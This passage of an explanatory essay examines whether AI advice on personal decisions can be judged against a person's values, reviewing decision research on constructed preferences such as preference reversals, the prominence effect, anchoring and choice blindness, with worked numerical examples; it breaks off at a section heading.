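# Constructed preferences and the test of whether AI advice fits a person's own values

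## Relying on advice when there is no right answer

Constructed preferences are preferences that people form while choosing or being asked what they want, as opposed to preferences they already hold and only have to report. The idea comes from decision research, the area of psychology and economics that studies how people choose. It bears on artificial intelligence because many people now ask chatbots what to do about a job, a partner or an illness. Nobody can mark advice on such questions right or wrong, so the natural substitute is to check whether it fits the person's values. That check assumes those values already exist, which research on constructed preferences gives reasons to doubt.

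### Advice on questions with an answer key

*Appropriate reliance* means following advice when one should and setting it aside when one should not. Most research on it uses tasks with a known answer. For example, a participant reads a criminal defendant's profile and predicts whether the police will arrest that person again. An AI system offers its own prediction, the participant gives a final answer, and the experimenter compares that answer with the defendant's actual record.

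When advice is either correct or incorrect, it is easy to say when people should rely on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, defines appropriate reliance as telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Over-reliance is then accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Both terms describe what people do, and *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates over-reliance from trust because a user in a hurry may accept a system's output without having much faith in it.

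Counting the errors takes some care. In 20 of the 22 experiments participants decide alone first, then see the advice, and then may revise. The first decision matters because a person and an AI system can make the same mistake independently. The older method of counting files that case under over-reliance, although the advice changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues introduced another method in 2023, which 10 of the 22 experiments use, and it covers only the cases where the first decision and the advice differ. A yes-or-no question then has four possible outcomes:

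| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI system |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on oneself |

If a participant starts out wrong 40 times when the advice is right, and switches 30 times, the score for taking useful advice is 75 per cent. If the same participant starts out right 20 times when the advice is wrong, and holds firm 12 times, the score for resisting bad advice is 60 per cent. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which studies AI systems with systematic errors, notes that calculating these scores requires the person's own uninfluenced decision as a baseline. Researchers can get this in a laboratory, but someone who has spent a month discussing her marriage with a chatbot may not have an uninfluenced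 decision.

"Correct" in these counts means correct in hindsight. Guo, Wu and colleagues objected to this two years before the review, in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024). Under the usual definition at the time, a person relies appropriately on an AI system by submitting its recommendation when it is correct and not submitting it when it is incorrect. They found that this definition leads to contradictions. Teams of a human and an AI system often do better than the human alone but worse than the system alone, which suggests that people follow the system too little. Yet when researchers count errors in the usual way, most of the loss comes from people accepting the system's wrong recommendations, which suggests that they follow it too much. Judging by hindsight also mistakes bad luck for bad judgment. If a system is right nine times in ten and a person follows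 it on the one occasion it is wrong, the usual definition classes this as over-reliance, even though the decision was sensible.

Guo and colleagues propose a replacement that starts from a *reliance level*, the probability that a person follows the AI system's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. They compare this level with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two recommendations and draws the best possible inference from them. A person over-relies if her level is higher than the ideal one and under-relies if it is lower.

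They then measure what the mistakes cost. Let R be the ideal decision-maker's expected score, and R₀ the score from always following whichever of the two, human or system, is better on average. Let B be the person's actual score, and M the best score anyone could reach while following the system exactly as often as she does. Then:

- reliance loss = (R − M) / (R − R₀)
- discrimination loss = (M − B) / (R − R₀)

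With made-up scores of R = 80, R₀ = 70, M = 78 and B = 73, the reliance loss is 0.2 and the discrimination loss is 0.5. This person follows the system nearly as often as she should, but in the wrong cases. Separating the two losses is useful because they have different remedies. Telling her how accurate the system is will help reduce the reliance loss but may do little about the discrimination loss.

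This account of reliance is better than the one it criticises because it judges people by what they could have known. But it still needs an answer key, since each of the four scores comes from comparing an answer with the truth, which the paper writes as *y*. Without *y*, R, M and B are undefined, and so are "too much" and "too little" reliance.

### Questions without an answer key

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied how people bring personal questions to large language models. They argue that questions such as whether to quit a job or whether a relationship is right have no agreed answer, because the answer depends on changing circumstances, incomplete information and the user's own values. They add that existing methods for studying reliance were designed for tasks such as coding and looking up facts, and that the line between appropriate use and over-reliance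 is less clear outside such tasks. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly conclude that over-reliance is harder to detect in life choices and ethical judgments, where it may also matter more.

Some decisions have no single right answer because they depend on the person's values. Incomplete information alone does not have this effect. Someone predicting arrests also has incomplete information, but a fact still settles whether the prediction was right. A patient with advanced cancer, by contrast, may have to choose between another round of chemotherapy and care that aims only at comfort. Doctors can estimate how many weeks the treatment might add and how many of those weeks the patient would spend in hospital. A chatbot can get these estimates wrong, but even if it gets them all right, two patients with the same prognosis may reasonably choose differently, because one would endure a lot to live until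 a grandchild's birth and the other wants above all to be at home.

Waiting does not reveal the right answer either. A prediction about a defendant can eventually be checked against the defendant's record, but a person who leaves a marriage learns only how life goes after leaving, not how it would have gone if she had stayed.

People often ask AI systems such questions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier to search about 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026 for those in which people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives. It found 37,657, or roughly 6 per cent. Of these, 26 per cent concerned work and careers and 12 per cent concerned relationships. The sample covers only one company's users, who are not representative of the public, and transcripts alone cannot show what people did afterwards.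 A 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), offers some evidence on this. Its participants reported following an AI system's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

### The value-consistency test

If the right answer depends on a person's values, perhaps we can judge her reliance on advice against those values. Under the *value-consistency test*, a person relies well on advice if the advised option is the one her own values favour.

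The test needs to distinguish values from preferences. If it compared the advice with whatever the person ended up preferring, anyone who followed the advice willingly would pass. A *preference* is a ranking of particular options, such as taking a job over declining it. A *value* is a broad aim that guides many choices, such as security or achievement. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Who's in Charge?*, between guiding principles that hold across situations and shallow preferences that operate only in specific instances. They count a person as disempowered partly to the extent that her actions depart from her values.

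The test has three steps:

1. Obtain a *values record*, meaning whatever will serve as the statement of the person's values: a questionnaire score, a ranking, a history of conversations.
2. Work out which option the record favours.
3. Compare that option with the advice.

The values record now replaces *y*. Over-reliance now means taking the advised option when the record favours another, and under-reliance means rejecting the advised option when the record favours it. Neither error implies that the advice was bad in general, since the same recommendation can suit one person and not another.

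Researchers already use the idea in several forms. In medicine, a measure called value concordance compares a patient's choice with the patient's stated values. *Values in the Wild* (2025) includes a scale for rating how subjective a conversation with an AI system is. The top level covers conversations whose core topic has no correct answers, such as how to prioritise one's life goals, and success at that level depends on alignment with personal values.

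The fullest example is an experiment with 121 participants by Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. For the first step, they used the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which participants rate how similar they are to each of 21 described people. For the second step, they wrote eight everyday dilemmas that each set two values against each other. In one, the choice is between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. If a participant scores higher on benevolence than on achievement, the party is her "value-favored" option. For the third step, the researchers used the match between option and advice to build three AI advisors for each participant, rather than to grade reliance. One advisor recommended the value-favored option and argued from the participant's higher-scoring value. Another recommended the same option but argued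 from the competing value. The last recommended the opposite option but argued from the higher-scoring value.

When asked which advisor they would consult, participants chose the last one most often, in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent for the advisor that matched them in both respects. Under the value-consistency test, anyone who followed the last advisor's recommendation would be over-relying. Participants were choosing whom to consult, not whose advice to follow, and a person may well want to hear the best case against her own inclination, so the result does not refute the test. But it could also mean that the option derived from the questionnaire was wrong for some participants. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures a match with people's measured values, and not necessarily with the decisions they would make.

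The second step can go wrong even if the questionnaire is accurate. To illustrate their design, the researchers describe a parent who cares most about family and has to choose between a promotion and more time with the children. Putting family first seems to favour the time at home, but it can equally favour the promotion if the extra money is how the parent will look after the children in the long run. To exclude such ambiguity, the researchers started with 200 dilemmas and kept the 18 that met their conditions, which included two language models independently naming the same pair of opposed values and rating the fit as high. Some dilemmas were rejected for reasons other than ambiguity, such as not being everyday enough, but people asking for advice cannot filter their dilemmas at all.

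### A job in another city

A simple case helps to show what the second step involves. A woman has an offer of a better job in another city, and her partner wants to stay where they are. She asks a chatbot whether she should take it. Two things matter to her in this decision, her career and her relationship, and she scores each option on both, out of ten:

| | Career | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
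| Moving | 9 | 3 |
| Staying | 4 | 7 |

The scores alone do not settle anything, because moving is better on one count and staying on the other. She also needs a *trade-off weight*, which expresses how much one consideration counts against another when she compares the options. Call the weight she gives to her career *w*, a number between 0 and 1, so that the relationship gets the remainder. An option's total is then

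*w* × career + (1 − *w*) × relationship.

The total for moving is 9*w* + 3(1 − *w*), or 3 + 6*w*, and the total for staying is 4*w* + 7(1 − *w*), or 7 − 3*w*. They are equal when *w* is 4/9, about 0.44. Her values favour moving if *w* is higher than that and staying if it is lower.

Suppose the chatbot recommends moving and she accepts the job. If *w* is 0.6, moving scores 6.6 and staying scores 5.2, so she has relied on the advice appropriately. If *w* is 0.3, moving scores 4.8 and staying scores 6.1, so the same decision on the same advice counts as over-reliance. If she had turned the job down, she would have under-relied in the first case and acted appropriately in the second. A small difference in *w* can reverse the verdict, since 0.4 favours staying and 0.5 favours moving.

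So applying the test requires knowing *w*, or at least whether it is above or below 4/9. Her values may not determine it. She can care deeply about achievement and about the people close to her, and say so on every questionnaire, without ever having decided how much of one she would give up for the other. Any procedure for finding *w* is an *elicitation*. She might choose between options, rate them, put a price on them or answer the chatbot's questions about what matters to her. Each procedure also involves some *framing*, the choice of words and reference point used to describe the options. For example, the chatbot can truthfully describe the move as gaining a career or as losing a shared home.

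If *w* were like her height, these would be more and less accurate ways to measure something that existed before the conversation. But a *constructed preference* is one she forms while being asked about it or while choosing, rather than one she recalls from memory, and a trade-off weight can form in the same way. If *w* does not exist until someone asks for it, what happens to the test?

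## Experiments in which the way of asking changes the answer

If a trade-off weight exists before anyone asks about it, different ways of asking should lead to roughly the same answer. A person who prefers one of two options should also demand more money to give it up, and a random number mentioned beforehand should make no difference. Psychologists and economists have tested predictions like these since about 1970, and people often violate them. The effects vary in size, and some have replicated much better than others.

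### Choosing a bet and pricing a bet

The earliest of these experiments used simple bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with almost the same expected value, which is the average amount a bet would pay per play if someone played it many times. One pair was:

| | Possible win | Possible loss | Expected value |
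|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

The long shot's expected value, for example, is 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2.

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, the researchers told them to imagine owning a ticket for each bet and to name the lowest price at which they would sell it. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. Across six pairs, the answers divided like this:

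| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students chose the safe bet 51 per cent of the time, and in 83 per cent of those cases they then put a higher price on the long shot, which is called a *preference reversal*. Of the 173 students, 127 reversed every time they had chosen a safe bet. They were not indifferent between the bets, since they rated the strength of their preference for the bet they had chosen at about 3 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, whether or not they later reversed.

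Careless answers can also produce contradictions, so Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether carelessness could explain the pattern. Suppose people truly prefer the safe bet in a proportion *p* of cases, and sometimes report the wrong preference by mistake, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. Call the four shares in the table *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, reading along the rows. Then, whatever the two error rates are,

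*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / ((*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)).

The left side can never exceed 0.25, the value it takes when *p* is one half. It was 0.295 in the data, and 0.315 and 0.270 in two further experiments, so no value of *p* fits. One kind of contradiction made up 42.5 per cent of the answers and the other 3.1 per cent, but the two should be equally common if *p* is one half, the value that comes closest to fitting.

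The researchers think people use the information differently in the two tasks. To price a bet, people start from the amount they could win, because it is already in dollars, and adjust it down for the odds and the possible loss. They usually adjust too little, so they price the long shot too high. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point.

Their second experiment supports this. It used 49 pairs of bets and asked 66 students what they would pay to play each bet. When the long shot carried the larger possible loss, people chose the safe bet 73 per cent of the time, and when the safe bet carried it, only 34 per cent of the time. The size of the loss had no comparable effect on prices. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the safe bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but their choices hardly changed (−0.03). So the size of the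 loss mainly affected choices, and the size of the prize mainly affected prices. Reversals were less common in this experiment, at about half of the choices for the safe bet, because people name less extravagant prices as buyers than as sellers.

In a third experiment, 14 men played for real money with a roulette wheel. They received long instructions and reminders of their earlier answers, but 11 still reversed their preferences at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic kept a transcript of an interview with one participant. He had three times chosen a bet with 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points over a bet with 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600. Yet he priced the safer bet at 400 points each time and the riskier one at 500, then 650, then 550.

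This pattern can cost a person money. If an experimenter sells him the long shot for 550 points, he will swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and then sell the safe bet back for 400. He is then 150 points poorer, owns neither bet, and should be willing to repeat the same trades. When the researchers pressed the 11 men who had reversed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing how this "money pump" works. The other two refused to change their answers and insisted that these reflected their true feelings.

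*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) tested whether people who gamble for a living or for fun would be more consistent. At the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, 44 volunteers, including seven casino dealers, completed 53 games with their own money. Each game took between one and four hours, and the results ranged from a win of $83.50 to a loss of $82.75. Among the favourable pairs of bets, players chose the safe bet 229 times, but in 185 of those cases (81 per cent) they then put a higher price on the long shot.

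The casino game also included unfavourable bets, on which players would lose on average. These bets help rule out the possibility that players set high prices simply because they want to keep their bets and play them. With unfavourable bets, the theory predicts that people will start from the large possible loss and be too eager to get rid of the long shot, even when they have just chosen it. That happened in 76 per cent of cases. This figure is less secure than the one for favourable bets because the researchers set aside 182 of the 530 pairs of answers, mostly those in which a player treated one bet as worth having and the other as worth paying to avoid.

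Economists had good reason to doubt the effect, because the standard theory of choice assumes that prices and choices express the same preferences. David Grether and Charles Plott published the best-known attempt to discredit the finding in 1979, in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*. They listed 13 possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion and participants' distrust of psychologists, and designed experiments to rule most of them out. Their results instead became the most persuasive evidence for the effect. Participants who received a flat fee reversed 56 per cent of their choices for the safe bet, and those who played for real money reversed 70 per cent.

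### Choosing between options and making them equal

Most personal decisions trade one thing a person cares about against another. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic studied such trade-offs in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988, reprinted 2012) by comparing choice with *matching*, in which a person fills in a missing number to make two options equally attractive.

In one of their problems, traffic accidents kill about 600 people a year in Israel, and the government is considering two safety programmes:

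| | Expected deaths per year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Programme X | 500 | $55 million |
| Programme Y | 570 | $12 million |

When participants had to choose between two programmes, 67 per cent took programme X, which saves more lives than programme Y and costs $55 million. Another group saw the same table with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Someone who wrote in $40 million as the cost of X, for example, should prefer Y when X costs $55 million. The group's answers implied that only 4 per cent preferred X.

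Programme X saves 70 more lives and costs $43 million more, so choosing it implies that a life is worth at least about $614,000. Most people who chose between the programmes were willing to pay that, but almost nobody in the matching task was, even though both groups came from the same population and saw the same problem. The researchers concluded that the relative weight people give each consideration depends on the task, and that the more important consideration, here the number of lives, counts for more in choice than in matching. They called this the *prominence effect*.

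There are two main explanations for this. One is that people choose by looking for a qualitative argument, such as "lives matter more than money", whereas filling in a number makes them work out how much of one thing to exchange for another. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* supports this explanation with a wider range of tasks. People favoured the option that was better on the more important consideration most when they chose or judged how strongly they preferred one option, less when they rated the options, and least when they matched them or gave a monetary equivalent. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* instead argues that the difference comes from the task's goal, because people give the more important consideration more weight when they are trying to tell options apart than when they are trying to make them equal. On either explanation, a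 questionnaire that uses ratings and an adviser who asks for a straight choice may lead to different estimates of how much the same person values each consideration.

The effect has held up in large samples, with some qualifications. In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022) ran a preregistered test, fixing their analysis before collecting data. They asked 1,217 Swedish adults to compare two treatments for a fatal cancer. One cost a million kronor per patient and killed 1 per cent of those treated. The other killed nobody, and participants stated the cost that would make the two equally attractive. Later in the survey, they had to choose between the same treatments, with their own figure filled in. Ninety per cent chose the safer treatment. In a similar problem about a spinal operation with a risk of paralysis, 94 per cent chose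 the safer option. Among specialists in health-care priorities, who might be expected to have more settled views on the matter, the figures were 81 and 86 per cent.

Those percentages cover only 660 of the 1,217 adults in the cancer problem and 844 in the spinal one, because Persson and colleagues excluded anyone whose figure for the safer treatment was no higher than the cost of the riskier one. Also, a person who is indifferent between two treatments but must choose may pick the safer one as a tie-breaker without contradicting her earlier answer. The Swedish percentages, taken alone, are therefore weaker evidence of inconsistency than they appear. The Israeli traffic problem avoids this difficulty because most people's choices and most people's matching answers favoured different programmes, which a tie-breaker cannot explain.

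The woman with a job offer in another city could face the same discrepancy. Suppose a chatbot asks how high the career score for staying would have to be for the two options to be equal, and she says *c*. With her other scores as before, setting the totals equal gives

*w* = 4 / (13 − *c*).

If she says 5, then *w* is 0.5. Staying would need a career score of 5 to be as good as moving, and it has only 4, so her answer favours the move. If the chatbot instead asks her to choose, and she regards her relationship as more important than her career, the prominence effect makes her more likely to say she wants to stay. If she does, advice to take the job would fail the value-consistency test when the values record comes from her choice, though it would pass when the record comes from matching.

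### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether an irrelevant number would affect what people were willing to pay. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. A random procedure decided which answer might lead to an actual purchase, so the questions were not purely hypothetical.

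Students with high numbers offered much more. The fifth of the class with the lowest numbers would pay $16 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the highest would pay $56. For a box of Belgian chocolates, the averages were about $10 and $21. Each fifth had only about 11 people, so these differences are imprecise. But the correlation between number and price was statistically significant for all six products, ranging from 0.32 to 0.52.

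More than 95 per cent of the same students put a higher price on the keyboard than on the trackball, and on the better wine than on the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues called this combination of arbitrary prices and consistent rankings *coherent arbitrariness*. Their explanation is that people have a range of acceptable prices in mind, say $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. If someone is offered the bottle at $40, she declines because the price is above her range. If the price is $25, which is within the range, she may say yes for some trivial reason. She then treats that answer as a precedent, so she values a better bottle at more than $25. All her later prices will be consistent with each other and with her first answer, although that answer could easily have been different.

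The researchers then looked for the same effect where people knew exactly what they were pricing. They played a shrill 30-second sound to 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked one group whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, asked another whether they would do so for 50 cents, and suggested no amount to a third. Everyone then named the payment they would require to hear the sound for various lengths of time. The average was 40 cents in the 10-cent group, 60 cents in the 50-cent group and 44 cents in the third group, so most of the difference came from the higher number.

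A trade-off weight could also be a range. If the woman with the job offer has a rough sense that her career should count for somewhere between 0.35 and 0.55, that range includes the tipping point of 4/9, so it doesn't settle what she should do. Her first answer to a question about the weight might then determine her later answers. Her consistency through a long conversation would therefore be poor evidence that she had a definite weight to begin with.

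How large these effects are is a matter of dispute. Maniadis, Tufano and List, in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), repeated part of the work and found a weaker effect, which *Maniadis, Tufano, and List (2014) on Anchoring Effects* (2015), a summary on an economics blog, puts at no more than about half the original size. They also argued that researchers should be cautious about surprising first findings in general. The argument depends on how likely a claim was to be true before anyone tested it. If that probability is π, the chance of detecting a real effect is *P*, and the chance of a false alarm is α, then the probability that a positive finding is true is

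*P*π / (*P*π + α(1 − π)).

With made-up values of 0.1 for π, 0.8 for *P* and 0.05 for α, the probability that the claim is true is 0.64. So even a well-run experiment with a clear result would leave about a one-in-three chance that a surprising claim is false, though successful replications would quickly reduce that chance.

Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), the three behavioural scientists behind the blog Data Colada, argued in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that Maniadis and colleagues had wrongly diagnosed a failure to replicate anchoring, because the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones. A repeat experiment can produce a smaller estimate that is too imprecise to contradict a larger one. Other evidence does suggest, however, that the original effects were unusually strong. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Maniadis found very weak anchoring effects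 for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. A meta-analysis of 53 studies by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides in 2021 found a moderate effect on average, with large differences between studies. An irrelevant number can probably change the price people put on something, but it is unlikely to triple it.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Reporting a price or a weight is unfamiliar, so people might find it easier to say which of two options they just picked, and why. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people can do this in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, participants then received the photograph they had chosen and explained their choice. On three of the 15 trials, the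 experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

Participants noticed only 13 per cent of these swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even counting everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. Most people went on to explain why they had picked a face they had in fact turned down, and some cited features that only this face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to look at the photographs, but detection did not depend on how similar the two faces were.

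Judging which of two strangers' faces is more attractive is a trivial decision, so Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). Their 160 participants filled in a questionnaire about moral principles or current moral issues, and a trick clipboard then reversed the meaning of two of the statements. When participants read their answers back and discussed them, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of the position they had taken minutes earlier.

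None of this shows that a preference changed, because a person might defend the wrong photograph out of politeness or inattention and still prefer the other face. Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested this in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014) by having participants choose between the same pairs of faces a second time. Participants were now more likely to pick the face they had first rejected and then been given by trickery. They also rated those faces as more attractive when shown them individually at the end.

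This experiment avoids a problem in earlier research on how choices affect preferences. Since the 1950s, psychologists have observed that people rate an option more highly after choosing it. But as Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010, a choice is also evidence of what someone already liked. If ratings are a little unreliable, the chosen option will tend to get a higher rating the next time even when the person's preferences haven't changed. In the face experiment, an existing preference would have pushed the second choice back towards the face the participant had really chosen, but the choice moved towards the other face.

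Changes in political opinions can last at least a week. Strandberg and colleagues, in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), secretly altered some of the answers 140 people had given about political issues. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations. Those who accepted an altered answer tended to move towards it, both later in the session and a week afterwards. The shift was considerably larger among participants who had also given arguments for the altered position. A second experiment with 232 people reproduced the result.

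There is therefore good evidence that people fail to notice swaps, but the evidence for lasting change is thinner and comes largely from one group of researchers in Sweden. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a paper on how AI systems influence what people want, review the wider research on how choices alter later preferences and conclude that they do so most often when the original preference is weak or uncertain. In a larger decision, such as whether to move to another city, a person who is sure she wants to stay is unlikely to be persuaded to leave by a mistaken record of her own words, but someone who has been wavering for weeks might be.

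### Considerations that shift during the decision

Choice blindness experiments depend on deceiving participants, whose preferences change after they make a decision. Dan Simon, Daniel Krawczyk and Keith Holyoak found that preferences also change without deception, while people are still deciding. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (2004), they asked participants to choose between two job offers that differed in commute, office, salary and holidays, each better in some respects.

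Participants rated how desirable each of these features was and how much each one mattered to them, first before they knew about the offers and again after reading them. Their second ratings had shifted to fit the job they favoured. Someone leaning towards the job with the short commute now cared more about commuting and thought less of the other job's advantages. By the time she decided, the choice looked easier than one would expect from her original ratings. The researchers call this a *coherence shift*.

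Some participants gave their second ratings before committing to a choice, while they still expected more information, and their ratings had already shifted. So the shift is not simply a way of justifying a choice already made. In another version, the researchers gave one of the companies a much more attractive location. More people then favoured that company's offer, and their ratings of the other features also shifted in its favour, although a better location does not affect how much a longer holiday is worth.

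According to Simon and colleagues, the mind treats a decision as a network in which considerations that support the same option strengthen each other and weaken those that support other options. A small early advantage for one option spreads until most of the considerations favour it. Holyoak and Simon had described a similar process in 1999, using a fictional libel case. Participants first rated a set of legal arguments separately. They later came to see nearly all of the arguments as favouring whichever side they decided for, even though the arguments had little to do with each other.

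If a weight moves in this way, when a person's values are recorded can determine whether advice passes the test. Suppose the woman's *w* is 0.40 before she starts thinking about the offer and 0.50 once she has begun to lean towards accepting it. Her earlier ratings favour staying and her later ones favour moving, although she has learned no new facts about the job.

These shifts appear to be temporary. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Simon and colleagues asked participants to rate the features again after a delay and found that the ratings had largely returned to their original levels. The Swedish political experiments found lasting effects, but the results are hard to compare because participants in those experiments believed they had already taken a public position. If coherence shifts do fade, a person may make an important decision using weights that she did not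 hold a month earlier and will not hold a month later.

### Query theory

Several of these findings would make sense if people work out what they want by searching their memory, and if the result depends on where they start. That is the central idea of *query theory*, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan set out in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007). They wanted to explain why people usually demand more money to give up an object, such as a coffee mug, than they would pay to get it. The usual explanation is that people dislike losing what they own. Query theory explains it by the order in which buyers and sellers think about reasons:

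1. A person facing a decision puts questions to her memory, such as "Why would I want this mug?" and "Why would I not want it?"
2. She answers the questions one at a time, and the situation determines which comes first. A seller begins with reasons to keep the mug, while a buyer begins with reasons to keep the money.
3. The first question brings up more reasons, partly because attention flags and partly because recalling one set of reasons makes the opposing set harder to recall.
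4. Her preference reflects the balance of the reasons that have come to mind, so it leans towards the answer to whichever question came first.

Ordinary memory research supports the interference in the third step. If people learn a list of words and then see some of them again as a hint, they often recall fewer of the remaining words than people who get no hint. Query theory assumes that much the same happens with reasons.

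To test the theory, researchers ask people to type out their thoughts as they decide, and then calculate whether the favourable ones came earlier. If *F* is the median position of the favourable thoughts in the list, *U* the median position of the unfavourable ones and *n* the total number of thoughts, the score is

2(*U* − *F*) / *n*.

If a person writes down three reasons for moving to another city and then two against, her favourable thoughts are in positions 1 to 3 and her unfavourable ones are in positions 4 and 5, so *F* is 2, *U* is 4.5 and the score is 1, the highest possible. If she had listed the two reasons against first, the score would be −1. In the mug experiments, sellers had higher scores than buyers, as the theory predicts.

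People might list thoughts only to justify a price they have already settled on. So the researchers also told some sellers to think first about the reasons against keeping the mug, and some buyers to think first about the reasons for having it. The gap between selling and buying prices shrank or disappeared. This is better evidence than the lists, because the researchers controlled the order of the thoughts and the prices changed as a result. Writing thoughts down may still make people more deliberate than usual, so the process could work differently when nobody asks for a list.

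Later work has applied the theory to other decisions, such as whether to take a smaller reward now or a larger one later. In a study by David Hardisty, Johnson and Elke Weber, people could pay a surcharge to cover the carbon emissions of a flight or another product. Some saw the surcharge described as a carbon offset and others as a carbon tax. The word "tax" put many Republicans off but made little difference to Democrats. Republicans who saw the tax label also tended to think of objections before benefits. So the same wording can lead different people to consider different questions first, and an adviser cannot be sure of avoiding this effect just by choosing neutral words.

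The theory explains some of the experiments better than others. It provides a natural explanation for why giving arguments for an altered political answer made the change larger, since a person who has just searched for reasons on one side will find it harder to think of reasons on the other. It is less useful for explaining why a man prices a bet by starting from its prize and adjusting downwards. He seems to have trouble converting odds into money, rather than forgetting a particular reason, so people probably construct preferences in more than one way.

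### Missing preferences and distorted ones

Even where a finding is solid, it can be hard to say whether people lacked a preference or had one that the procedure distorted. Lichtenstein and Slovic took the second view of their casino players. They wrote that the strain of combining different kinds of information can lead people to judgments that "do an injustice" to their underlying values. If so, a better procedure than pricing might have recovered the players' values. Ariely and colleagues were more doubtful about their students. They thought the students either had no personal values for ordinary products or could not retrieve them.

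A preference reversal does not tell us which of these interpretations is right, because both predict that choices and prices will disagree. Experiments on choice blindness and coherence shifts are more informative, because in them the preference itself seems to change, and later answers change with it. But these are also the results with the least agreement about how long the changes last. Reversals and the gap between choosing and matching are far better established. They show that a person's trade-off weight can depend on the procedure, but not that she had no weight before it.

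Not every change in the question changes the answer. A preregistered replication with 1,026 participants found no consistent support for Eldar Shafir's 1993 report that people focus on an option's good features when they choose and on its bad ones when they reject. Shafir's idea, which features in many accounts of how preferences depend on the task, implies that an option with striking advantages and striking drawbacks could be both the one that most people choose and the one that most people reject.

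The stronger effects also appear mostly where the options are close. Lichtenstein and Slovic paired bets of nearly equal expected value, and Persson and colleagues had participants choose between treatments they had just said were equally attractive. When one product was plainly better than another of the same kind, almost all the students in Ariely's experiment ranked them the same way, regardless of their social security numbers.

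For the woman with the job offer, the effect of a shift in her weight *w* therefore depends on how far *w* is from the point where the answer changes. With her original scores, a shift from 0.4 to 0.5 crosses that point. Suppose instead that her partner is willing to spend half of each week in the new city, so that moving scores 6 for the relationship rather than 3. The total for moving becomes 6 + 3*w*, the total for staying is still 7 − 3*w*, and they are equal when *w* is 1/6. Moving then comes out ahead at both 0.4 and 0.5, so the same shift doesn't change the answer.

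## What a person has settled before being asked

Charles Plott's 1979 experiments with David Grether failed to discredit preference reversals, but Plott still thought people had consistent preferences. His *discovered preference hypothesis*, proposed in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), holds that people must learn what their preferences are "through a process of reflection and practice". On this view, someone who prices the long shot above the bet he has just chosen is making a beginner's mistake.

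Paul Slovic, who had discovered those reversals with Sarah Lichtenstein, instead concluded in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), from two decades of research, that preferences are often constructed. The value-consistency test depends on Plott being right, at least about the decisions on which people seek advice.

### Learning by practice

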